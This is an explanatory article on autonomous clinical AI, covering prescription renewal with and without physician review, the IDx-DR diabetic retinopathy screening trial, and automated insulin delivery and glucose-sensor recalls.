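# AI in patient care without clinical oversight: knowledge of the patient, exposure to hacking, and what physician review changes

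## What clinical oversight is and why its removal is disputed

Clinical oversight is review by a licensed clinician who can change or stop what an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides about a patient. Most medical software has only displayed readings or suggested diagnoses, leaving the decision to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. An autonomous clinical AI is a system whose diagnosis, dose or prescription takes effect without a clinician approving it. A few such systems are now in use. Supporters think they can cut costs and reach patients who wait too long for care or get none, while many physicians' organisations think they remove a safeguard.

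Renewing a blood-pressure drug is among the most routine medical decisions. Suppose a 62-year-old woman has taken a common one, lisinopril, for three years and has a week's supply left. Ordinarily, a physician reviews her recent readings, her other medications and her blood tests for kidney function and potassium (the drug can disturb both), and may ask whether she has felt dizzy. The physician then renews the drug, changes the dose or asks her to come in. If the clinic uses AI with approval, software reads the same chart and drafts a 90-day renewal, which the physician must sign before the prescription goes out. If the AI acts alone, the software reads the chart, asks her some questions and sends the prescription to the pharmacy.

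She usually gets the same tablets whichever way the clinic works. The difference shows when something has changed that isn't in her chart. For example, she may have started taking over-the-counter ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. Ibuprofen can raise her blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, damage her kidneys, so a person or the AI has to find out that she is taking it.

### In the loop, on the loop, and the levels of autonomy

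In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person approves each AI decision before it takes effect. In human-on-the-loop oversight, a person monitors the system, reviews samples or alerts, and can intervene, but does not approve each decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, reserve on-the-loop oversight for low-risk work. Their example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and refers cases it cannot classify to a person.

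The practical difference is when the physician can catch an error. A physician in the loop can stop a bad renewal before the woman takes any of the medication. A physician on the loop may find it a week later in a sample of renewals, when the finding helps her less than it helps later patients, though it can help them considerably. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish the radiologist who corrects one AI-written report from the system designer who monitors results over many cases and retrains the model when accuracy slips, but they count both as oversight.

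A February 2026 report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American non-profit that evaluates health technology, sorts AI prescribing into four levels, using blood-pressure drugs as the example.

| Level | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Displays blood-pressure trends | Reads the data and decides on any change |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Recommends a change of dose, or flags readings that are out of range | Must approve |
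| 3. Supervised autonomy | Tells the patient to change the dose, following an approved algorithm | Steps in only if readings cross a safety threshold |
| 4. Full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions | Nothing |

A human is in the loop at level 2 and on the loop at level 3. PHTI called level 4 "hypothetical" because no product cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, operated without oversight. That is true of blood-pressure prescribing, but in other areas of medicine FDA-authorised devices already diagnose diabetic eye disease and adjust insulin without a clinician approving each result. In a Utah pilot that began in October 2026, software will also issue new prescriptions for acne creams before a physician reviews them, starting after the first 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without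 A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

PHTI's report, which came out of a workshop of health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal agencies, is optimistic about the upper levels and describes the evidence for them as building. The randomised trials it cites tested tools at levels 1 and 2. They found better adherence to treatment guidelines and modest falls in blood pressure, with clinicians still making the decisions. For level 3, the report cites pilots of automated coaching. The case for level 4 is thinner than the report's tone suggests, because trials of software plus a clinician cannot show how the software performs without one. Workshop participants proposed a cautious route to the higher levels, modelled on the training of junior hospital doctors, in which a system would be given more independence as it demonstrated competence.

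AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, wants the closest regulatory scrutiny for systems that act on patient data with no clinician in between, and considers tools that work through a clinician generally lower in risk. This treats a clinician's approval as a safeguard in itself, which is reasonable only if their review makes patients safer.

### The four jobs of a clinician's check

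John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". A clinician reviews AI output to catch errors, add knowledge of the patient, notice manipulation and take responsibility.

**Catching errors.** AI systems make mistakes that a trained person can sometimes see at once. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the example of a model that learns to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from past hospital records. If most of the sepsis cases in those records were in intensive care, the model may treat being in intensive care as the warning sign and underestimate the risk to a patient on an ordinary ward whose blood pressure is falling, whereas a nurse at the bedside would look at the blood pressure. Large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on text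 that underlie medical chatbots, also produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones. In one evaluation that AHRQ cites, 7.1 percent of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages were judged to pose a severe risk of harm.

Physicians' organisations most often stress that oversight supplies knowledge of the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote in April 2026 that each refill calls for a fresh look at dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said he often finds that a patient's history or situation has changed after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He is also concerned about blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. In a June 2026 letter, the American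 College of Physicians added adherence and treatment goals to the list, and pointed out that a refill request can lead a doctor to discover that a condition is worsening. A plan that fits the disease but not the patient's non-medical circumstances, such as a drug she cannot afford, is a contextual error, and software can make one even when every laboratory value is correct.

Reviewing physicians vary in how much they know about the patient. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II describes the human in the loop as someone who "presumably knows the patient". The qualifier is needed because a family doctor who has treated the patient for ten years may know about the knee and the ibuprofen, but a physician whom a company employs to approve renewals from a queue works from the same chart as the software.

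Gaube and colleagues include spotting malicious interference among the duties of human oversight. In security specialists' terms, an attack can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability.

- *Secrecy of data (confidentiality).* An intruder copies the medication lists of everyone who uses the renewal service.
- *Correctness of data (integrity).* An intruder changes a dose from 10 mg to 40 mg, or deletes the entry recording a stomach ulcer.
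- *Availability of the system.* An intruder shuts the service down, renewals stop, and patients run out of tablets.

A clinician's review protects against some of these attacks much better than others. A physician approving renewals cannot see that someone has copied the database. She might catch a false dose if it clashes with what she remembers or would expect, so an attentive reviewer is a real obstacle to that kind of attack. A shutdown is obvious without review, but a clinic will cope with it better if it still has people who can renew prescriptions by hand.

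**Carrying responsibility.** When a renewal harms a patient, the patient needs to know who is responsible. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the governance of clinical AI, argues that patients should be able to identify that person, ask for a human to reconsider, learn the reasons and obtain a remedy. PHTI notes that liability has historically fallen on the clinician in control and that developers may have to take it on if their systems are to act alone, but the question is still unsettled.

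Keeping the clinician involved does not fully settle the dispute either. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo needless and possibly harmful procedures. If she overrides it, she must document and justify her decision, and she is liable for the delay if the software turns out to be right. They argue that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a harsher term for the doctor's position, the "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

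A physician can take responsibility for a prescription renewal by signing it, even if she hasn't read the chart. The other jobs of oversight require attention, and much of the dispute is over how much attention she has to give.

### Two meanings of "patient understanding"

Critics of autonomous AI often warn of a loss of patient understanding, a phrase that covers two worries. One is about knowledge of the patient, meaning what the clinician or system making the decision knows of her history, circumstances and wishes. The other is about patient comprehension, meaning what she understands of the diagnosis, the treatment and the part AI played in them.

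A decision-maker can be well informed about a patient who doesn't understand her own care, and the reverse is also possible. Software with ten years of records may have more information about the woman on lisinopril than a locum who has never met her, yet she may still have no idea why her dose went up. She may also fully understand a plan that is wrong for her. Better records and better questions improve the decision-maker's knowledge but not her understanding.

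A clinician's presence does not guarantee understanding either. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87 percent probability of being malignant, along with a heat map of the regions that most influenced the result. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist can report the conclusion and point at the map, but she does not know the reason. Explaining the algorithm in more detail is unlikely to help, since too much technical information tends to make patients give up and defer to the doctor. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how certain the result is in practical terms, where the system is known to be weak and what the alternatives are, and then checking whether they can repeat it. She also notes that the right under European data-protection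 law to an explanation of the logic behind a decision applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". A clinician's sign-off, which is meant to protect the patient, may therefore weaken the patient's claim to be told how the software reached its result.

### The case against relying on review

Opponents of clinical oversight argue that review is slow, scarce and unreliable. A prescription renewal that waits for a signature can arrive after the tablets have run out, and where clinicians are few, the alternative to AI alone may be no treatment. Reviewing clinicians often lack the time or training to find the software's mistakes, so their approval reassures people without protecting patients.

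PHTI cites figures showing that about 120 million American adults have high blood pressure and only one in four has it under control, although the drugs are cheap and work well. Participants in its workshop wanted AI compared with the care people now get, not with ideal care. Care falls further short in poorer countries, and Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call it unrealistic, and possibly dangerous, to make safety there depend on a human reviewer always being available. They also think human-in-the-loop review works mainly as symbolic reassurance everywhere. Price, too, concludes from a growing body of research that physicians are poorly prepared to review AI's work. Human involvement may even worsen results. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to studies in which AI alone outperformed people using the same AI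 on complex medical reasoning, but concedes that such tests resemble licensing examinations more than the breadth of daily practice.

Defenders of oversight can answer that this is an argument for doing it properly. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, name four conditions: the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. This is a fair reply, but defenders who make it concede that a name on an approval form is not a safeguard. Meeting these conditions also takes clinicians' time, which autonomous AI is meant to save.

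A hypothetical example shows how the argument can favor either side. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for renewals, and the drug has become unsafe for 100 of them.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with a problem whom a test correctly identifies. If the software flags 90 of the 100 unsafe renewals, its sensitivity is 90 percent, and it misses 10.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the problem whom the test correctly clears. If the software clears 810 of the 900 safe renewals, its specificity is also 90 percent, and it holds up 90 patients for no reason.
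- **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to rejecting it. Suppose a physician reading the 10 missed charts cold would spot the danger in 8, but with the software's "safe to renew" in front of her spots it in only 5. The 3 extra misses are automation bias.

Sensitivity matters here because software can agree with physicians on most renewals and still miss every unsafe one. If 10 renewals in 1,000 were unsafe, software that renewed everything would agree with a perfect physician 99 percent of the time but have a sensitivity of zero. The American College of Physicians says in its letter that agreement between an AI tool and its physician reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use alone. The College also warns of automation bias as a reason to keep physicians in charge, but that bias is equally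 a reason to doubt the value of their approval.

If the physician now reviews all 1,000 renewals, she knows from experience that half of the software's 180 flags are false alarms, and she mistakenly approves 6 of the 90 renewals that it correctly flagged as unsafe. She also catches 5 unsafe renewals that the software missed, so 89 are stopped in total, compared with 90 by the software alone. Without automation bias, she would have caught 8 of the missed renewals, bringing the total to 92. Review may still be worthwhile, because if she also dismisses 70 of the 90 false alarms, 70 patients get their tablets without a needless delay.

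## Diabetic eye screening without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye exams. Malvina Eydelman of the FDA said in a 2018 announcement, reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development, that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year.

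The FDA authorised IDx-DR to diagnose diabetic retinopathy from photographs taken in a family doctor's office, without needing a clinician to read them. It was the first such system the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The product is now called LumineticsCore, as *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes, and its maker, Digital Diagnostics, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

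### From photograph to referral

Suppose a 55-year-old man with type 2 diabetes sees his family doctor. He has no trouble with his eyes and has never been diagnosed with retinopathy. A staff member, who may have had only four hours of training in eye photography, takes two pictures of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. A program on the clinic's computer sends the pictures to the company's server.

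An algorithm first checks the pictures for focus, colour and exposure, and whether they show the right part of the retina. If they fail, the operator retakes them. In the trial, after three failed attempts, the operator gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and then had up to three more attempts. About 65 percent of participants needed only one set of pictures, and 24 percent needed the drops.

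The diagnostic algorithm then uses separate detectors for three signs of retinopathy: tiny bulges in the vessel walls, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines their outputs to determine whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy, a category that also includes swelling of the macula. American ophthalmologists recommend yearly checks for patients below that level and closer follow-up or treatment for those who reach it. The result takes less than a minute, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*. The clinic refers patients with a positive result to an eye care professional, and those with a negative result should repeat the test in 12 months.

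Sometimes the software cannot give a result even after the patient has had dilating drops. The FDA instructs clinics to retest such patients at once or refer them, because a cataract or advanced retinopathy may be spoiling the images. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an online record that reproduces the FDA's decision, lists this rule among the product's warnings.

At the visit, the family doctor still reviews the result and advises the patient about the referral, but does not judge the photographs, which many family doctors would not feel able to do. The specialist who would otherwise have looked at the retina is not involved.

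### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care practices across the United States between January and July 2017. Practice staff with no previous experience of eye imaging ran the system. Certified photographers then photographed the same patients again, in stereo and covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned the macula to measure its thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures by majority vote without knowing the software's answers. The researchers treated these grades as the correct diagnosis, or reference standard.

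The Wisconsin readers and the software both produced results for 819 patients. The readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of these cases. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 patients. After a statistical adjustment, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. The software produced a result for 96.1 percent of the patients whom the readers could grade.

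If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild retinopathy, those rates would produce the following results.

| Software's answer | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: refer | 87 | 84 |
| Negative: retest in a year | 13 | 816 |

The software would wrongly clear 13 people and wrongly refer 84. About half of the 171 referrals would be correct, compared with 73 percent in the trial, where the disease was more common, partly because the researchers had sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The table assumes that everyone's pictures are usable. At the trial's rate of unusable pictures, 39 of the 1,000 people would get no result and would also need a retest or a referral.

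Most of the missed cases were relatively mild. The software flagged everyone with the more advanced grades of retinopathy, including all 16 patients with the proliferative form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina. When the researchers also counted macular swelling that showed up only on the thickness scan, 51 patients had sight-threatening disease. The software missed 4 of them, all of whom had macular swelling.

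The trial had no group in which an ophthalmologist checked the software's answers, so nobody knows how many of the 25 missed patients a reviewer would have caught. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases, judged by the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients and their results varied widely, but they make it hard to assume that a specialist's examination would have done better than the software.

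IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff founded the company. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the end, which is a reasonable protection. The sensitivity figure is also less certain than it looks. The target was 85 percent, but the formal test only had to rule out a true value below 75 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2. If the software had been wrong about every patient without a grade from Wisconsin, sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent. An almost identical version had scored 97 percent on a laboratory set of images, so moving to ordinary clinics, with novice photographers and a stricter reference standard, lowered sensitivity by about 10 points.

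### Do patients go to the specialist?

Finding retinopathy helps only if the patient is then treated, and many people never attend the follow-up appointment. Giving patients the result during the screening visit might lead more of them to attend, because the doctor or nurse can explain it in person.

The clearest test of this idea took place in Rwanda, with a different AI system. Researchers immediately told half of the 275 people whom the software had marked for referral, and told the others three to five days later, after a human had graded their pictures. Attendance was 51.5 percent in the first group and 39.6 percent in the second, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined this trial with five other studies and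 found that patients in the AI programmes were 1.89 times as likely to attend (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Results varied greatly between studies, and some of the AI programmes also sent patients reminders or telephoned them to arrange the appointment.

A larger trial in Tanzania, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, found a similar effect, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Among those who needed a referral, 35.9 percent of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2 percent of the standard screening group, so most people in both groups did not attend in that time. The AI group received their results and counselling immediately and face-to-face, while the standard group received both by telephone weeks later. Some of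 the benefit may therefore have come from the face-to-face counselling.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes a US test of IDx-DR on patients aged 8 to 21, an age group for which the FDA had not cleared it. All 81 patients assigned to the AI test completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of the 82 told to see an eye specialist. This is a large gain, though an unsurprising one, because the AI test was offered on the spot. Of the 25 patients with a positive result, 16 (64 percent) then went to a specialist. The researchers compare this with the 22 percent of the other group who completed an eye examination, but that comparison favors the AI because only the patients with a positive result had just learned that they might have eye disease.

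Evidence from routine care is more modest. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* covers more than 17,000 patients at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, between 2019 and 2021. The share of adults with diabetes who had a yearly eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted autonomous AI than at clinics that did not. Among Black patients, the rate rose by 12.2 points at the clinics with AI and fell slightly at the others. The clinics were not assigned at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

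Leigh and colleagues point out that a human grader, in the clinic or on a live video link, could give an answer during the visit, as autonomous software does. Few health systems have enough graders to do this, so in practice the alternative to the software is a delayed answer or no screening.

### Photographs that the software cannot read

Later studies of accuracy have mostly supported the trial when the pictures are good, but getting good pictures has proved harder. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) compared the system with an ophthalmologist's examination through dilated pupils in 875 patients. Among patients whose pictures the software could analyse, sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 94.4 percent and specificity was 90.5 percent. Staff could not get a picture through an undilated pupil in 10.5 percent of patients, and the software could not analyse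 the pictures of another 26.1 percent. Every measure of accuracy fell when the researchers included these patients.

Other programmes have also had many unusable images. In the review by Leigh and colleagues, 35 percent of images were unusable in an American programme that used IDx-DR without drops. The figure was 58.3 percent in a Thai programme, published in 2025, that used different software, although it began to use drops partway through. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) excluded 62 of 336 images for poor quality. Young people are easier to photograph, and Wolf and colleagues got a usable result from every patient without drops.

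An unreadable picture is safer than a wrong answer if the clinic follows the rule and refers the patient. But a clinic that skips the drops to save time may send a third of its patients to specialists, whose workload the software was supposed to reduce. The trial's 96.1 percent applies to a procedure in which staff were willing to make six attempts and wait half an hour for the drops to work.

### Why the FDA accepted it

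Instead of requiring review of each patient's result, the FDA set limits in advance. The software can be used only to answer one question about one disease, in adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but never with retinopathy, and with one model of camera. The company had to state beforehand how large a change to the algorithm would require a new application. Staff need training, and the clinic must have somewhere to send patients who get a positive result or no result.

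Screening without a specialist works partly because it requires little knowledge of the patient. The decision to renew a blood-pressure drug may depend on whether the patient is taking ibuprofen for a painful knee, whereas the screening software only has to detect signs of retinopathy in a photograph. The clinic still has to check that the software is suitable for the patient. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and the clinic has to ask about these symptoms because the software cannot.

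The consequences of an error are also limited. A positive result leads to an examination by an eye care professional, who can correct a false positive before treatment. A false negative is more serious, and the FDA's reasoning about it, which Innolitics reproduces in full, is less convincing. The agency argued that retinopathy progresses slowly, that later tests would offer more chances to find it, and that annual eye examinations would catch some of the missed cases. But it had authorised the product largely because half of patients skip those examinations.

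In a separate study, operators put 24 people through the whole procedure 10 times each, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. That consistency is desirable in a diagnostic device, but it suggests that a patient whom the software wrongly clears today would probably get the same answer tomorrow, so repeating the test is not an independent second opinion. A test next year helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see by then.

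The developer also accepted responsibility for the software's diagnoses. At a meeting reported by the American Medical Association (AMA), Abràmoff argued that a company whose AI does a specialist's work must "assume liability", as a doctor does for a diagnosis. AMA policy likewise holds developers of autonomous systems responsible for harm caused directly by a system's failure or misdiagnosis. Doctors then don't have to answer for software they can neither inspect nor safely ignore, a problem Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe. This arrangement is uncommon. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls it "exceptional", and Doctronic, the company behind an AI prescribing service in Utah, disclaims liability. Some proposals to license autonomous systems would address liability by law.

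This kind of liability covers a wrong diagnosis, but probably not a clinic's failure to pass on a correct one or a patient's inability to get to the specialist. It also does not cover diseases the software was never meant to find.

### What a specialist might have seen

IDx-DR does not look for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, or for age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. People with diabetes may have a higher risk of glaucoma. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* includes a warning that patients should not rely on IDx-DR to detect any disease other than diabetic retinopathy.

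The trial gives a rough idea of what screening only for retinopathy misses. The Wisconsin readers noted an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 patients. The software referred 5 of them for retinopathy but not the other 6. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of those 6 had some form of glaucoma. The readers also saw deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration in 26 patients, 13 of whom the software did not refer. In total, 19 of the 819 patients, or roughly 23 in 1,000, had one of these signs and were not referred. The researchers caution that the trial was too small to measure such findings reliably.

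A specialist seeing the patient in person could do more than read the images, such as measure the pressure in the eye, which may be raised in glaucoma. Software can also cover more than one disease. The system in the Rwandan trial reported on retinopathy, other abnormalities of the macula, and the optic disc. But each additional disease would need its own evidence of accuracy and its own referral route, and screening for glaucoma or macular degeneration does not have the same record of preventing blindness as screening for diabetic retinopathy.

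The risk to a patient depends heavily on what he understands about the test. Suppose the 55-year-old man has early glaucoma and tests negative for retinopathy. If he knows the software checked only for retinopathy, he still has a reason to book a full eye examination. But he may put it off if he thinks the result means his eyes are healthy, and he could lose some of his sight to glaucoma.

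## Automated insulin dosing

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body's cells take up sugar (glucose) from the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none and must take it for life. Many people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin, eventually need it too. The right dose changes with meals, exercise, illness and sleep. Too little insulin raises blood glucose, and a severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much can cause confusion, then unconsciousness, and occasionally death.

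In automated insulin delivery, software does much of this dosing. Its decisions take effect within minutes, whereas a specialist checks an eye-screening referral before any treatment.

### Sensor, algorithm and pump

*Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* (Jain and Upadhyay, 2026) describes automated insulin delivery systems as combining continuous glucose monitoring with insulin delivery controlled by an algorithm. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes wears one.

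1. A sensor on her arm or abdomen measures glucose in the fluid around her cells and transmits a reading every few minutes.
2. The control algorithm, a program in the pump or on her phone, uses the recent readings and the insulin she has already received to predict where her glucose is heading.
3. The pump gives more insulin, less or none, through a small tube under the skin.
4. The next readings show the effect, and the algorithm adjusts the dose again.

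The MiniMed Fit, a pump the FDA cleared in November 2026, can give a correction dose as often as every five minutes, according to its maker, MiniMed (2026). At that pace, a system makes up to 288 decisions a day, far more than any clinic could approve one by one. Most current systems are "hybrid", meaning that the patient still has to enter meals and the software handles the rest.

Her clinician chooses the settings before she starts, including her background rate of insulin, the amount she needs for a given meal and how far one unit lowers her glucose. After that, no clinician sees the individual doses. The clinician may review several weeks of stored data at her next appointment and change the settings, which is human-on-the-loop oversight and corresponds to level 3 on PHTI's scale. Only the woman or someone caring for her can stop a bad dose in time.

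### Time in range and severe lows

Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose spends between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) pooled seven randomised trials of Control-IQ, the algorithm in Tandem's insulin pumps, in people with type 1 diabetes. Time in range was 11.75 percentage points higher with Control-IQ than with standard therapy (confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97), or almost three more hours a day. Daytime lows barely changed, so most of the daytime improvement came from less time with high glucose.

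The gain looks larger in type 2 diabetes. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 trials with 786 adults and found an increase of 22.14 points, or more than five hours a day. The evidence is also more limited, because there are few such studies and many are small (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery in People With Type 2*).

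Severe lows, in which the person needs someone else's help, are rare and therefore hard to measure in trials. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (2025) reports a six-month trial at 32 centres. Among participants whose average glucose was already fairly good, those using automation spent about 70 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL (4.8 percentage points) than those injecting insulin. The rate of severe lows with automation was 1.82 per 100 patient-years, or about one episode among the 129 people in the automated groups over six months. That is too few to show whether automation prevents severe lows. Some people in the injection groups had no continuous sensor, so the sensor's readings and alarms may account for part of the benefit.

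*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes a test in 26 adults on dialysis of a fully automated system, in which users do not have to enter meals. Participants' blood glucose was in the target range 52.8 percent of the time with the system and 37.7 percent with conventional treatment. One participant had an episode of severe low blood glucose during the automated period, but the algorithm was not running at the time.

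People with type 1 diabetes have long worked out most of their own doses without a doctor approving each one, so automation mainly replaces the patient's arithmetic. Keeping the patient in charge of the final decision does not necessarily improve results. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues of an adaptive AI adviser that suggested doses for people to inject. Participants accepted 78.7 percent of its mealtime suggestions, compared with 93.5 percent from an ordinary dose calculator, and their time in range was no better with the AI adviser. The analysis covered only 33 people and could not show whether the rejected advice would have helped them.

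### A voice assistant that adjusted insulin

An earlier experiment automated a slower decision, how to adjust a daily dose of long-acting insulin. Many people with type 2 diabetes take one such injection a day, and the dose has to rise in steps until their morning glucose reaches a target. Clinicians typically adjust it at visits three to six months apart, so patients can remain on too little insulin for a long time.

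*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 32 adults at four Stanford primary care clinics. Sixteen received a smart speaker with software built on Amazon's Alexa. In a daily conversation of about two minutes, they reported their morning glucose and the insulin they had taken, and the software told them what dose to take next. The other 16 kept a daily log while their clinicians adjusted the insulin as usual.

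The median time to the optimal dose was 15 days with the assistant. With usual care, fewer than half of the patients reached it during the 56-day trial. By the end, 13 of the 16 people using the assistant had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. There were 11 milder episodes with the assistant and 10 with usual care. The assistant reduced the dose after each of the 11.

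The assistant could adjust doses only within narrow limits. A clinician selected each patient's starting dose, glucose target and rules for changing the dose, and the protocol included a maximum dose. The software followed fixed rules based on published guidelines, with emergency instructions for very high or low glucose readings. Clinicians could see the data in real time, and they adjusted the protocol for 4 of the 16 patients.

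Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues that uses the trial as evidence that AI could soon outperform physicians in some areas of care. The trial is weak evidence for that claim because it mostly compared frequent with infrequent dose adjustment. The assistant changed the dose 7.3 times per patient on average, compared with 1.6 times in usual care. A nurse applying the same rules by telephone every few days might have done as well. Patients reported most of the data themselves, and average glucose rose in the usual-care group, which may have exaggerated the benefit.

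### How a false reading becomes an overdose

An algorithm can calculate correctly and still give a dangerous dose if the sensor is wrong. Suppose the 30-year-old woman's true glucose is 100 mg/dL but her sensor reads 180. Her target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40. A simple program that corrected the whole difference at once would give her

(180 − 110) ÷ 40 = 1.75 units.

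She needed no correction. The 1.75 units would lower her glucose by 70, from 100 to about 30, where she could have a seizure or lose consciousness. The 30 is approximate, since she might eat and her liver would release some glucose. But if the sensor kept reading 80 too high, it would show 110, her target, when her true glucose was 30.

Automated systems have several kinds of limit that reduce this danger.

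- **Partial corrections.** The system gives part of the calculated dose and waits for more readings. If it gave 60 percent, she would receive 1.05 units and fall to about 58, which is still low but which most people can treat themselves with sugar.
- **Counting active insulin.** The algorithm subtracts insulin that is still working, so it does not give another 1.75 units five minutes later because the reading is still high.
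- **Dose caps.** A maximum prevents a very large overdose, but 1.75 units is an ordinary dose and would probably pass.
- **Suspension for lows.** The pump cuts or stops insulin when it predicts low glucose. This helps much less when the sensor is reading 80 too high.

An alert can also prompt the user to investigate. The Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump, has an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert, which the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* says may appear when glucose does not respond as expected to extra insulin. Such an alert might help the user notice a sensor stuck on a high reading.

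The most direct safeguard is a second measurement. A clinician approving the dose remotely would see the same reading of 180 and probably approve the same 1.75 units, whereas a finger-prick test would show a glucose of about 100. Vandhna Sharma, an endocrinologist quoted in WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026), advises patients to confirm low readings with a finger-prick and to compare the sensor with how they feel. Even a working sensor can lag behind blood glucose by up to 15 minutes. Comparing readings with symptoms helps less when someone is asleep or no longer feels the early signs of low blood glucose.

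In July 2024 Abbott recalled three lots of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor because some gave falsely high readings. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths. According to *FDA recall Z-2692-2024*, the agency was concerned that users would calculate correction doses that were too large and fail to notice low glucose.

### The 2025 recall of sensors that read too low

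A much larger recall involved the opposite error. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) warned that a problem on one production line could make some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors give falsely low readings. About 3 million sensors in the United States came from that line, and roughly half had already expired or been used. A person who believes a false low may eat sugar or skip insulin, and an automated pump connected to the sensor would reduce or withhold insulin.

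Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. By January 7, 2026, it had reported a total of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

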